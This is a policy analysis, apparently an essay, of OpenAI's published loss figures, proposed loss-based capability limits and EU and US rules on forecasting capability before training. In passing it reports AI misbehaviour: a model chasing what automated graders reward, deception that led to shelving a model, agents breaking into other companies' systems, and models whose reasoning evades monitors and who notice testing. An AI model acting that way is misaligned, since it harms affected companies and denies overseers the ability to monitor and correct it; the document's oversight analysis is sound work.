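The first ChatGPT and a model that answers open mathematical questions differ in loss by only about 0.23. Mowshowitz reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, went further than Pachocki's admission and wrote that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

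OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year. After it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions arrived one after another in a single Slack thread. Someone who had correctly predicted that loss a year earlier could not have used it to predict those answers, and the pairs in the table were matched only in hindsight.

Pachocki's expectation for 0.68 to 0.70 has the same gap. He acknowledges that OpenAI does not know what the new abilities will be and may not be testing for them. He also attaches no probability to the prediction, which would be very hard to score. If a model reached 0.68 and nobody noticed anything new, the tests might have missed a new ability, while almost any impressive result could count as the predicted one.

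A safety team cannot tell from such a statement how close the model will be to a risk threshold either, because a loss of 0.69 does not correspond to any of OpenAI's threshold definitions. The range could still help a developer schedule testing. The developer could save snapshots at losses of, say, 0.72, 0.71 and 0.70 during pretraining and give each to testers with a broad brief, instead of running only the tests it wrote for known dangers.

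### How soon a model might get there

An outsider can make a rough estimate of the date. As an illustration, suppose that the loss was 0.871 for a model released in February 2026, 0.761 for one released in November and 0.732 for the unreleased model. The loss then fell by 0.110 in nine months, or about 0.012 a month. The unreleased model would be 0.032 away from 0.70, which is less than three months at that pace. The result depends heavily on the slope:

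| Assumed pace | Months from 0.732 to 0.70 | Months from 0.732 to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 a month (the illustration) | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| 0.013 a month (Cotra and Denain's slope since February 2026) | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 0.0018 a month (their slope before that) | 17 | 28 |

The wait also depends on the starting date. The trend is based on release dates, and the unreleased model has none. Measured from the November model, the distance to 0.70 is 0.061 and the wait is five months. The difference arises because OpenAI's own staff may be using a model in this range well before the public can.

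The pace of 2026 may not last. It is estimated from nine months of releases, and loss falls in steps as companies finish large runs, so one run more or fewer could easily change an estimate of three months. Some of the fall may also come from a backlog. If OpenAI held back on pretraining until it had enough chips, the first large runs afterwards would bring a gain that later runs could not repeat as quickly. In 2025 Josh You of Epoch AI thought that even a fivefold yearly increase in computing capacity would be ambitious.

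The floor under the loss is another unknown. In his list of the metric's weaknesses in Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki says that he does not expect a loss of zero to be possible and that nobody knows how unpredictable OpenAI's code really is. Under the same assumption that every tenfold increase in compute shrinks the part of the loss above the floor to 0.8 of its size, going from 0.732 to 0.70 takes 4.6 times the compute if the floor is 0.50 and about 17 times if it is 0.60. Pachocki adds that near the floor, small improvements in loss will mean larger leaps in intelligence, so new abilities might keep appearing even as the curve flattens.

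Progress could also speed up. Pachocki thinks AI might find a series of fundamental improvements to pretraining "as soon as 2027", just as it suddenly began to answer open questions in mathematics. He points out that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years. If he is right, even the first row of the table is too slow.

### What the common limits would require

Pachocki proposes limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" that developers would commit not to cross before reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which are programs that read the reasoning a model writes before it answers and look for signs of deception or forbidden plans. These monitors work only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing, and 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速*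 (2026) reports that some of Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor. Pachocki expects current methods of auditing alignment to get worse, and models to notice more often when somebody is testing or training them. AI will probably help with monitoring research too, but he doesn't expect it to do so fast enough to match what it could do for pretraining.

The proposal would eventually have a series of limits, each with its own condition for going further. PYMNTS notes that Pachocki did not set the first limit or a date. The range from 0.68 to 0.70 would be an obvious candidate for the first limit, because his argument implies that a developer entering it does not know what it is about to build.

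A limit of this kind would give the loss forecast a practical use, because a developer would have to estimate before each large pretraining run whether the model would cross the limit, and loss is what it can predict best. The developer would still need to leave a margin for error. Suppose the limit is 0.70 and forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02. A run with a forecast of 0.71 then has a 31% chance of crossing the limit, and one with a forecast of 0.73 has a 7% chance. A large forecast error need not be serious, because staff can measure the loss throughout the run and stop it. They could not do that if the limit were based on, say, the results of a human study that takes months.

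On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned this into two general principles. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". It also proposes a series of capability thresholds and says developers should show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman call perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and want to use it alongside other evaluations. They think the conditions for passing the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

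The second principle is close to Pachocki's proposal, and it would cover pretraining, which OpenAI's September guidelines left out. The first goes much further. Altman and Brockman would limit even a perfectly aligned AI, because something far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control. They do not explain how to convert a loss into a distance from human intelligence, and it is not clear that a low loss on company code measures that distance. They also do not propose a number, a way to enforce the limits or a role for governments. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called their proposal a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

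### Comparing one laboratory's loss with another's

A common limit needs a common scale, which does not exist yet. Part of the difficulty is that companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models give a passage of code the same overall probability, with a total surprisal of 200. If one company's tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other's into 200, the first model has a loss of 0.80 per token and the second 1.00. That difference is as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and the models with "transformative" abilities. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this problem, since both models then get the same figure.

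The same issue may affect OpenAI's own series. The company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart does not correct for this. If the new tokenizer cuts code into fewer, longer pieces, the later models would look worse than they are, and some of the flat stretch after GPT-4 would be an artifact of the change. The change would not explain the fall in 2026, two years later.

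Training data is harder to correct for. A model trained on a lot of code will do well on a test made of code, however good or bad it is at biology. OpenAI's models may also have an advantage on OpenAI's code if they were trained on other software by the same engineers. Pachocki concedes that laboratories use different test sets and data mixtures, but believes that developers could find "transferable ways to compare" base models once they were open about their figures. An outside evaluator could, for example, try comparing the models on recent text from many fields, kept secret from all the developers. The developers would have to let the evaluator run their base models.

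Mowshowitz thinks the numbers need not be comparable between companies at first, because the changes between a single company's models matter most. This is true if the aim is to limit the *rate* of progress, as Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed, since each company could stay on its own scale. But a fixed ceiling of 0.70 on one company's scale would be meaningless on another's. Until somebody solves the problem of data, loss figures seem to me better suited to limiting the rate of progress than to setting the fixed limits that Pachocki has in mind.

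### Progress that leaves the loss unchanged

Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning step by step makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. OpenAI's models show how large this effect can be. By Mowshowitz's reading of the chart, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses. Many people saw GPT-4.5 as a disappointment, and You believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, while GPT-5.5 was well ahead of AISI's cyber trend. Anybody who set a limit by loss would have treated the two models alike.

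OpenAI replies that the standard would also include other evaluations. That is sensible, but those evaluations become less informative over time and depend on elicitation, which are the problems that made loss attractive. Pachocki can also argue that post-training only brings out capabilities already created in pretraining, so a limit on loss caps what any later stage could achieve. The experiments described earlier, in which loss predicted scores after a given amount of RL, offer some support for this argument. However, they do not show where the cap is, and the long flat stretch suggests that capabilities can rise a great deal before reaching it.

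Loss is also a poor guide to how a model will behave. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that user feedback was mostly negative when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The model could solve extremely hard problems but often failed to work out what the user wanted, and it tended to pursue whatever an automated grader would reward. Altman said the company had more work to do to make the new models pleasant to work with.

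### Noise, and Toby Ord's doubt

OpenAI admits that it has only a small amount of held-out data. Suppose, for illustration, that the surprisal of individual tokens has a standard deviation of 1.5. The sampling error of the average is then 1.5 divided by the square root of the number of tokens. With 10,000 tokens the error is 0.015, three-quarters of the width of the range from 0.68 to 0.70, and with a million it is 0.0015. The real error would be larger because neighbouring tokens in a program are related. Differences between two models are more reliable, because the same difficult passages raise the loss of both. A small sample could therefore make it unclear whether a model is within a fixed limit, but it is unlikely to have produced a fall of more than 0.1.

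Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible. It could happen if, for example, newer models trained on later versions of the same programs, or on code that OpenAI's engineers had copied elsewhere. They would then predict the old snapshot better without being more capable in general. OpenAI could test for this by measuring the same models on code written after all of them had finished training.

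The pattern in the loss figures is probably not just an artefact. OpenAI's models became much stronger at cybersecurity and mathematics in the same months, and the shortage of chips accounts for the flat part. But better post-training could also have produced some of those gains, so they do not confirm the exact slope, which an outsider needs in order to estimate when a model will reach 0.70.

### The incentive to go round a limit

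If developers may not go below a certain loss, they have a reason to improve their models in ways that don't lower it. A company just above the limit could use its compute for RL, better tools, or longer thinking, and stay within the rules while its models became more dangerous. It might also choose its training data with the test in mind. For example, a model trained on less code would score worse on a test made of code but could still improve at chemistry or persuasion.

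Under a limit on loss, a company near the limit would benefit from making its model look worse than it is. Auditors know to watch for the opposite, because companies usually want their test scores to look good. To detect a model made to look worse, an auditor would need access to the training data and the base model, and ideally would also choose the test text.

A limit on compute has an even larger loophole than a limit on loss, because it doesn't account for any improvements in methods. Tenobrus, a pseudonymous member of METR's staff, is not sure that perplexity is the right metric for pacing AI development, but considers it much better than compute alone because more efficient use of compute seems to be a very large part of the recent acceleration. A loss limit would account for efficiency gains in pretraining but not in post-training. A combined standard could add a limit on RL compute,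 though that would not account for better RL methods.

### Who has responded

METR's staff welcomed the publication. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote METR's analysis of the figures, called perplexity a natural metric to track and use for setting limits, and hoped other companies would follow. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thanked OpenAI and said it had shared more than Anthropic. Mowshowitz also approves, but says the metric misses "at least half the picture". He says METR confirmed that publishing had a real downside for OpenAI.

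Other laboratories have not publicly taken up the idea. The Vanguard USA found no mention of any developer agreeing to it in the post or in TechCrunch's report, and Hindustan Times noted that no loss figures from other laboratories were available. PYMNTS cites Google DeepMind researchers as saying that a low score does not prove accuracy, and Microsoft's AI chief as saying that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published a long essay a few hours after Pachocki's. According to 虎嗅网, he warned that superintelligence was coming and opposed handing society over to AI by default, but its account does not mention him backing a limit on loss.

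Anthropic's position matters most because it has itself asked for a slower pace. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has said that it prefers capability evaluations. He complains that it has not named a concrete alternative metric and calls on it to publish its own loss figures. Nathan Calvin suspects that the unredacted version of METR's report on Anthropic already contains these figures, though he says he has no inside information. Altman wants to pursue the matter under the September White House accord, in which several of the companies agreed to develop common safety standards.

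## What the law asks for before a model is trained

The EU's AI Act and the laws of California and New York do not require a developer to say, before a training run, how capable it expects the model to be. The closest thing to such a duty is in the EU's Code of Practice. Companies that have signed the Code estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have now. They give this estimate to a regulator in confidence, and it does not have to refer to a particular run. Most other duties concern compute, which a developer knows in advance, or the risks of a model that already exists.

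### The EU notice of a large training run

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model is in this class once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. *Article 52* (European Commission online edition) requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the criterion or it becomes known that it will. The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the criterion. If the criterion is compute, a compute figure is enough, and the provider need not say what the model will be able to do.

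The words "becomes known that it will be met" allow a company to give notice before the model exists. *Recital 112*, a passage from the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that developers allocate compute well ahead, so they can know before training is complete that a model will pass the threshold. It adds that early notice is especially useful for models planned for open release, since regulators can do less about them after release. However, notice given "before the training is completed" could still come after training starts, and neither passage says at what point in the planning a company "knows".

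For a frontier run, the choice moves the deadline by several weeks. In the earlier example, 100,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for 100 days, and the run passes 10²⁵ operations after about 2.9 days. A company that counts from that moment has until day 17 to notify the Commission. If it counts from the day its managers approved the compute, say 30 days before training, the notice is due 16 days before the run begins.

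Regulators can learn little about a model's danger even from an early notice. The example run uses about 35 times as much compute as the threshold, but its developer could send much the same notice as the developer of a model that only just passes it. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years, although they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies.

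A provider may use the notice to argue that its model, though above the threshold, "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If it argues this before training, it has to predict those characteristics, and this is the one case in which a capability forecast can enter the notice. The law therefore gives companies a reason to forecast low capability but does not require them to report that they expect high capability. The Commission can reject the argument if the provider has not supported it well enough.

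The Act also treats everything built on one pretraining run as the same model. The Commission's guidelines, quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), say that a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run" and includes all later development by the same provider. A company that puts an existing base model through a much larger RL run would therefore not have to notify the Commission of a new model, even if most of the gain in ability came from that run. The definition also excludes planning from the lifecycle, and many of the duties described below apply only during the lifecycle.

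### The estimate in the Code of Practice

Companies can use the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter matters only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models, as the European Commission explains. Signing is voluntary, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among those that have signed, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

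Each signatory writes a framework describing how it manages systemic risk. For each risk, the signatory defines tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The signatory also includes an estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds "the highest systemic risk tier already reached" by its models.

The European Commission's text allows this estimate to be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and companies may draw on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other providers. They must justify the estimate and state their assumptions and uncertainties. They also promise to use their best efforts to collect information for it from models already on the market.

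This is closer to an advance forecast than most of what companies have published, because it refers to a defined level and a date. But it is about the company as a whole, and a signatory need not name a training run, predict a score or say how far below the next tier its next model will be.

An official could still get a rough probability for one run by combining the estimate with the company's schedule for new models. Suppose a company gives a 20% chance of passing the next tier by the end of March and a 50% chance by the end of June. March ends without such a model, and the company will finish only one new model before July. The implied chance that this model passes the tier is (50 − 20)/(100 − 20), or about 38%. This works only if the company gives probabilities, which the Code permits but does not require. A company could also comply by giving a range such as "between six months and three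 years", from which the official could learn almost nothing about the next run.

How well a company can make the estimate depends on how it has defined the tier. An earlier version of METR's example framework has a cybersecurity tier for models that solve half of the challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. If a company's best model can do this only for two-hour challenges, the length it can handle must double twice to reach the tier. At the two doubling times AISI estimated, 8 months and 4.7 months, that would take 16 or about 9 months. This is only an illustration, because AISI measured at an 80% success rate, not 50%. A company can't do this calculation for a tier that depends on whether a model can attack "many" well-defended systems.

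### Who receives the estimate, and when

The estimate goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A signatory must finish its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model, and at least two weeks before putting it on the market. The signatory then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The table applies these deadlines to a company's first such model, using the same 100-day run.

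| Latest date for | If the company counts from passing 10²⁵ operations | If it counts from approving the compute, 30 days before training |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the Commission | Day 17 | 16 days before training |
| Finished framework | Day 45 | Day 12 |
| Copy to the AI Office | About day 52 | About day 19 |

On either reading, the AI Office might not see the first estimate until the run is under way. For later models, the Office already has a framework, but the estimate in it may be old, because signatories reassess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think them inadequate. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year.

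The public gets less information, because signatories publish only a summary of the framework, only where this is necessary to deal with systemic risk, and may remove sensitive commercial information. The drafters recorded that information about future developments is "understood as subject to change". This should make companies less afraid to put an honest estimate in writing, since a forecast that turns out wrong would not in itself be a false statement.

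It is less clear whether the AI Office can make good use of what it receives. In their July 2025 statement, the chairs wrote that nobody there was responsible for scanning the frontier of AI development. They recommended creating a foresight unit and supported a proposal to expand the AI safety unit to 100 staff.

### Tests during development and reports on future models

Signatories also promise to run quick tests throughout a model's lifecycle. They choose their own trigger points, such as time elapsed, training compute or stage of development. METR's example framework and OpenAI's 2023 draft policy both set a trigger point at every twofold increase in effective compute. The quick tests produce early warnings and measurements, and if the results are worrying, the company must assess the model more thoroughly.

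Other parts of the chapter require a company to look ahead but don't require a numerical forecast. Its safety margin must allow for "capability improvements after the time of assessment" and for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. This seems to mean that a company that has repeatedly underestimated its models needs a wider margin. If a company can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon become unacceptable, it must act before going further with that model. It must also state in its framework whether governments or other outsiders have any influence on decisions to go ahead with development. This requirement is relevant to a gap in Belfield's proposal, which doesn't define what an official should do after receiving an alarming forecast.

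The most direct statement about future capability is in the Model Report, which a company gives the AI Office by the time it puts a model on the market. The report describes how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, and how future versions and "more advanced models" may differ in capabilities and behavioral tendencies. The AI Office therefore receives some information about tendencies that a forecast of test scores leaves out, such as the deception that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. A company updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, with some exceptions.

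The Code calls only for a "high-level description" here, which a company could satisfy by writing that its next model will be better at long coding tasks. The timing is also tied to the last model's release. The report may well describe the next model in advance if pretraining begins a month after that release, but if it begins five months later, the company's plans may have changed and the next update could come after the run has started.

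Signatories should also tell the AI Office about developments that materially change the risks, such as "scaling laws that suggest novel ways of improving model capabilities". Knowing a signatory's new scaling laws would help officials check a run's compute against its expected capability, but the signatory would disclose them in the report on a finished model.

### OpenAI's published answer

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how its practices meet the new laws. The document is both the public summary of OpenAI's EU framework and the framework that California requires. It contains no estimate of when OpenAI expects to reach a higher tier. OpenAI may still have made one, since the Code lets a company leave such material out of the public version.

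If the full version contains estimates, the AI Office may already be able to check one of them. OpenAI's framework has three tiers for cyberattacks. The second corresponds roughly to the High level in OpenAI's own policy, and the third has almost the same wording as the policy's Critical level. OpenAI had already applied the High level to a model in February, so the estimate due under the Code in May would have been the date of its first Tier 3 model. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra met the Critical definition. It first warned the public of this in August, but it may have given the AI Office an expected date months earlier.

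Astra also creates a problem with the tiers, because the Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, and the May framework has none above Tier 3 for cyberattacks. OpenAI would have to define a fourth tier before it could estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the third.

OpenAI's public version defines no tiers for manipulation, meaning the use of AI to distort people's behaviour or beliefs. The company calls its approach "exploratory" and prefers to watch for manipulation after release. The Code requires companies to define tiers for manipulation, and a company without tiers cannot estimate when its models will reach one.

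OpenAI commits to very little testing during training. It says it "may from time to time" run quick tests at suitable points, such as when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risks have changed. It also says it may assess risks during development, but the main tests it describes come before release. It may do more internally, since it has said elsewhere that it takes regular snapshots of capability during frontier training.

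### What the Commission has done with its powers

The AI Office could deal with companies only informally until 2 August 2026. Since then, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict access to the EU market and fine providers, including those based outside the EU, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

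The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal questions in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of questions. One went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and summaries of training data. The other went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market.

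Incidents then took up much of the Commission's attention. After OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been and which took place in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, 2026, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*).

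None of these accounts mentions questions about expected capability or the timeline estimates. The Commission could probably ask such questions, since it may request any information it needs to judge whether a company is meeting its duties on systemic risk. For instance, it could ask a signatory what data an estimate is based on and whether the company has since revised the estimate.

Its stronger powers suit a finished model better than a planned one. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand access to a model's weights and to everything the provider's employees can reach. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of an infringement. The regulation does not mention stopping a training run, and officials cannot evaluate a model that has no weights yet.

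Virkkunen has also said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, cash.ch reports. This is a reasonable rule for finished products. But a company that expects to be told not to release its next model has a reason to keep its estimates vague. It would help if the Commission made clear that an alarming forecast leads first to preparation and questions.

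### The American order of 2023 and the rule that never took effect

The United States came closer than the EU to a rule about planned training runs. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, told companies to report to the federal government on "ongoing or planned activities" to train certain powerful models. Until the government set other criteria, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the data was mainly biological sequences. Companies also had to report how they protected the training process, who held the weights, and how finished models had done in safety tests, but the list didn't include the capabilities they expected a planned model to have.

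In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement the order through regular reporting. Each quarter, a company would have told the department whether it was training a model using more than 10²⁶ operations or planned to within six months. The department would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The questions could have covered, among other things, any information about a model's safety or about risks to national security, so officials could have asked what the company expected a planned model to be able to do.

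The proposed rule would have given the government Belfield's compute figure and approximate dates up to six months ahead, and let it ask for his fourth item, the expected capability. But President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the rule never took effect. In September 2026 there was still no broad federal requirement for developers to disclose "alarming new capabilities" that had not yet caused harm, according to an explainer by the broadcaster CNA.

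### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The definition includes a developer that has only started training and counts the compute it intends to use, so the law can apply before a model is finished. The main duties fall on companies with more than 500 million dollars in yearly revenue. They come at three points:

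- A company publishes a framework that explains, among other things, how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. It reviews the framework at least once a year.
- It publishes a report when it releases a new frontier model, with a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk.
- It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its *internal* use of models, normally every three months.

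None of these requires the company to say what it expects of a model before training it. The quarterly summary can reach officials before the public hears of a model, but it covers models that staff are already using. OpenAI's framework repeats the legal definition of a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage from one incident.

Forecasting could also become mandatory in California through a developer's own framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a company's framework said it would forecast each model's capabilities before training, as Anthropic promised in 2023 to do internally, the company would have to do so. The state can seek up to one million dollars for each violation, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to leave the promise out.

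SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements a company made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. This partly answers the worry that a written forecast would be used against the company that wrote it. An honest, reasonable forecast that proved wrong should be safe under this law, although the exemption does not protect the company from other lawsuits.

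New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law in its final form. Companies must publish a framework and issue reports when they release models, but the act does not add a requirement for a forecast before training. Companies must also report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, counts New York and Illinois, with its bill SB 315, among the states that have taken up California's approach. It describes an approach in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and the state checks their claims.

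That design could easily include a forecast. The state could check a simple claim by comparing a prediction made before training with a measurement made afterwards, and it would not have to prescribe how the company made the prediction.

### Guidance and proposals

Draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is clearer about the planning stage than any of these laws. NIST published the draft, which covers managing the misuse of powerful models, in July 2024 and revised it in January 2025. Its first objective is to anticipate misuse, and it advises developers to estimate a model's dangerous capabilities before building it, for example by comparing the planned model with existing ones. The guidance is voluntary, and companies that follow it do not have to send the estimate to anyone. But California's law requires companies to explain how they incorporate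 national standards into their frameworks, so a final version could have some indirect legal force.

The bills before Congress mostly deal with models that already exist. Fist, Khan and colleagues describe two of these bills in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to periodically send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would cover an internal model that "has demonstrated the ability" to speed up AI research substantially, so a company would not have to report that it only expects its next model to do this.

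Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, want companies to publish far more about the science of AI progress and how much of their research they have automated, so that outside experts can make their own projections. They do not want the law to require this. They would limit legal duties of public disclosure to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protections and the documents that set out how a model should behave. They argue that most frontier companies already know the industry's general technical figures, so publishing them would reveal little to competitors. This supports publication but does not explain why companies would start. OpenAI published its loss figures in November, and no competitor had followed by the end of the month.

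In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). If METR is right that AI's contribution to research caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, this information would improve an outsider's forecast more than a compute figure would. The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary and creates no legal duty to forecast.

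### The rules compared

Only the EU's Code asks companies to forecast passing a level of capability, and it asks this only of its signatories. Article 52 requires companies to give notice of an input to training, as the American order did. The state laws cover a company's methods and existing models, but not the expected capability of planned models.

| Rule | Trigger | Timing | What the developer provides | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Capability forecast? |
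|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 52 | 10²⁵ operations | Two weeks after the model meets the criterion, or the provider knows it will | Proof that the model meets the criterion | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of turnover | No, inputs only |
| EU Code, framework | Signing the Code and having a model with systemic risk | Within four weeks of the notice, then reassessed yearly | When it expects to exceed its highest tier so far | AI Office | None in the Code, but fines for breaching the Act | Yes, by date and not by run |
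| EU Code, Model Report | Putting a model on the market | By release, then usually every six months | How future models may differ | AI Office | As above | In general terms |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations | Ongoing, until revoked in January 2025 | Planned training, security, test results | US government | No longer applies | No, inputs and measurements |
| Proposed US rule of 2024 | A run above 10²⁶ operations, under way or planned within six months | Quarterly | Notice of the run, then answers to questions | Commerce Department | Never took effect | Only if officials asked |
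| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, and high revenue for the main duties | Yearly, on release and every three months | Thresholds, risk assessments, internal use | Public and state | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California's | From January 2027 | Framework, reports on release, incidents | Public and state | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| NIST draft guidance | Voluntary | Before development | An estimate of dangerous capabilities | Nobody outside the company | None | Recommended |

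## How a forecast could be specified, scored, checked and acted on

An official can hold a developer to an advance forecast only if a later test could prove it wrong. Companies' public claims about their models often fail this standard. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 such claims from 12 developers and found that only 21% could be directly verified from the material released with them, and that ambiguity was one of the main problems.

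Parts of a better system already exist. METR has drafted a policy in which a developer forecasts when its models will pass specified scores. The Marin project registers loss forecasts before its training runs, and in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. But no frontier developer appears to have let an outsider grade its forecasts of dangerous capabilities. The methods for grading them have to come from statistics and from fields such as weather forecasting and medicine, where people have long graded or registered predictions.

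### Fixing the terms

A forecast of a test score has to specify the version of the test, the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and the tokens it may spend on each task. Otherwise a developer can make a wrong forecast look right by changing the set-up.

A developer should also write down beforehand whether an attempt counts as a failure if the model cheats, runs out of time or exploits a fault in the task. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on its own scoring choices. Anyone who had forecast that time horizon could have claimed to be right under one set of choices and blamed the scoring under another.

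The forecast should be a range with a probability, such as "an 80% chance of a score between 36% and 62%". It should also give the chance that the model passes the score at which the company would strengthen its safeguards.

A forecast assumes a training plan, which may change. If a developer uses twice the compute it expected, a score above the forecast shows little about its skill at forecasting. But if every change of plan cancelled the forecast, a developer could make a small change to get out of any forecast that was going badly. Developers could avoid both problems by registering separate forecasts for half the planned compute, the planned amount and double that amount. The evaluator would then use the forecast for the compute actually used. Changes of method are harder to list in advance. An evaluator could keep the original forecast and record the change next to the result, because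 officials have to deal with the model the developer actually trains.

Developers also need a rule for counting compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that no standard method exists for deciding which activities to include, and its first principle is to count everything a project uses. For example, a developer might use 10²⁶ operations for the main run and another 5 × 10²⁵ to generate training text with an older model. If it counted only the main run, it would report a third less compute than it used.

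The developer should update the forecast at fixed points in training, for example at the end of pretraining, just before RL and halfway through RL. The original forecast has to stay on the record, and the evaluator should grade each version separately. A company that forecast 45% before the run and 70% a week before the end would have a good final forecast, but it would have given officials only a week's notice.

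### METR's template for less advanced developers

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is an example policy for developers whose models are well behind the best. The developer uses scaling laws to forecast how much training compute its models would need to exceed certain test scores, rather than to predict a planned model's score. The tests cover general knowledge and, using inexpensive measures, hazards related to weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. METR leaves the numbers blank but recommends setting the scores for the hazard tests well below those of human experts and leading models. For one test of laboratory protocols, it lists scores of 79% for a human expert and 57.4% for GPT-4o.

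Here is how the calculation could work, with invented figures. A developer's best model used 10²⁴ operations and solves 20% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test, and the threshold is 50%. The odds of success therefore have to rise fourfold, from 1:4 to 1:1. If the developer's smaller models suggest that ten times the compute multiplies the odds by 4.5, the model needs:

10^(log 4 / log 4.5) ≈ 8 times the compute

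Reaching the threshold would take about 18 times the compute if a tenfold increase only triples the odds, and about 6 times if it multiplies them by six. A run with four times the compute stays below the threshold on all three estimates. A run with ten times the compute would pass it on two of the three, so the developer should prepare for crossing the threshold before starting such a run.

A figure of this kind stays useful when plans change, because anyone can compare it with the new amount of compute. But better methods make it out of date, so the developer should state it in effective compute and recalculate it often.

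Under the template, the developer shares its scores and its scaling laws or estimated dates with an outside auditor every three to six months. Once its models pass one of the scores, the developer must write a safety case before each further increase in scale, showing that the next model will not pass a dangerous threshold without the necessary safeguards. An outside party must approve the case, and the developer may not exceed the approved scale. None of the frontier companies' policies described earlier gives an outsider this power before a training run. METR warns that this part of the template may not be adequate for the most advanced developers, for whom it would matter most.

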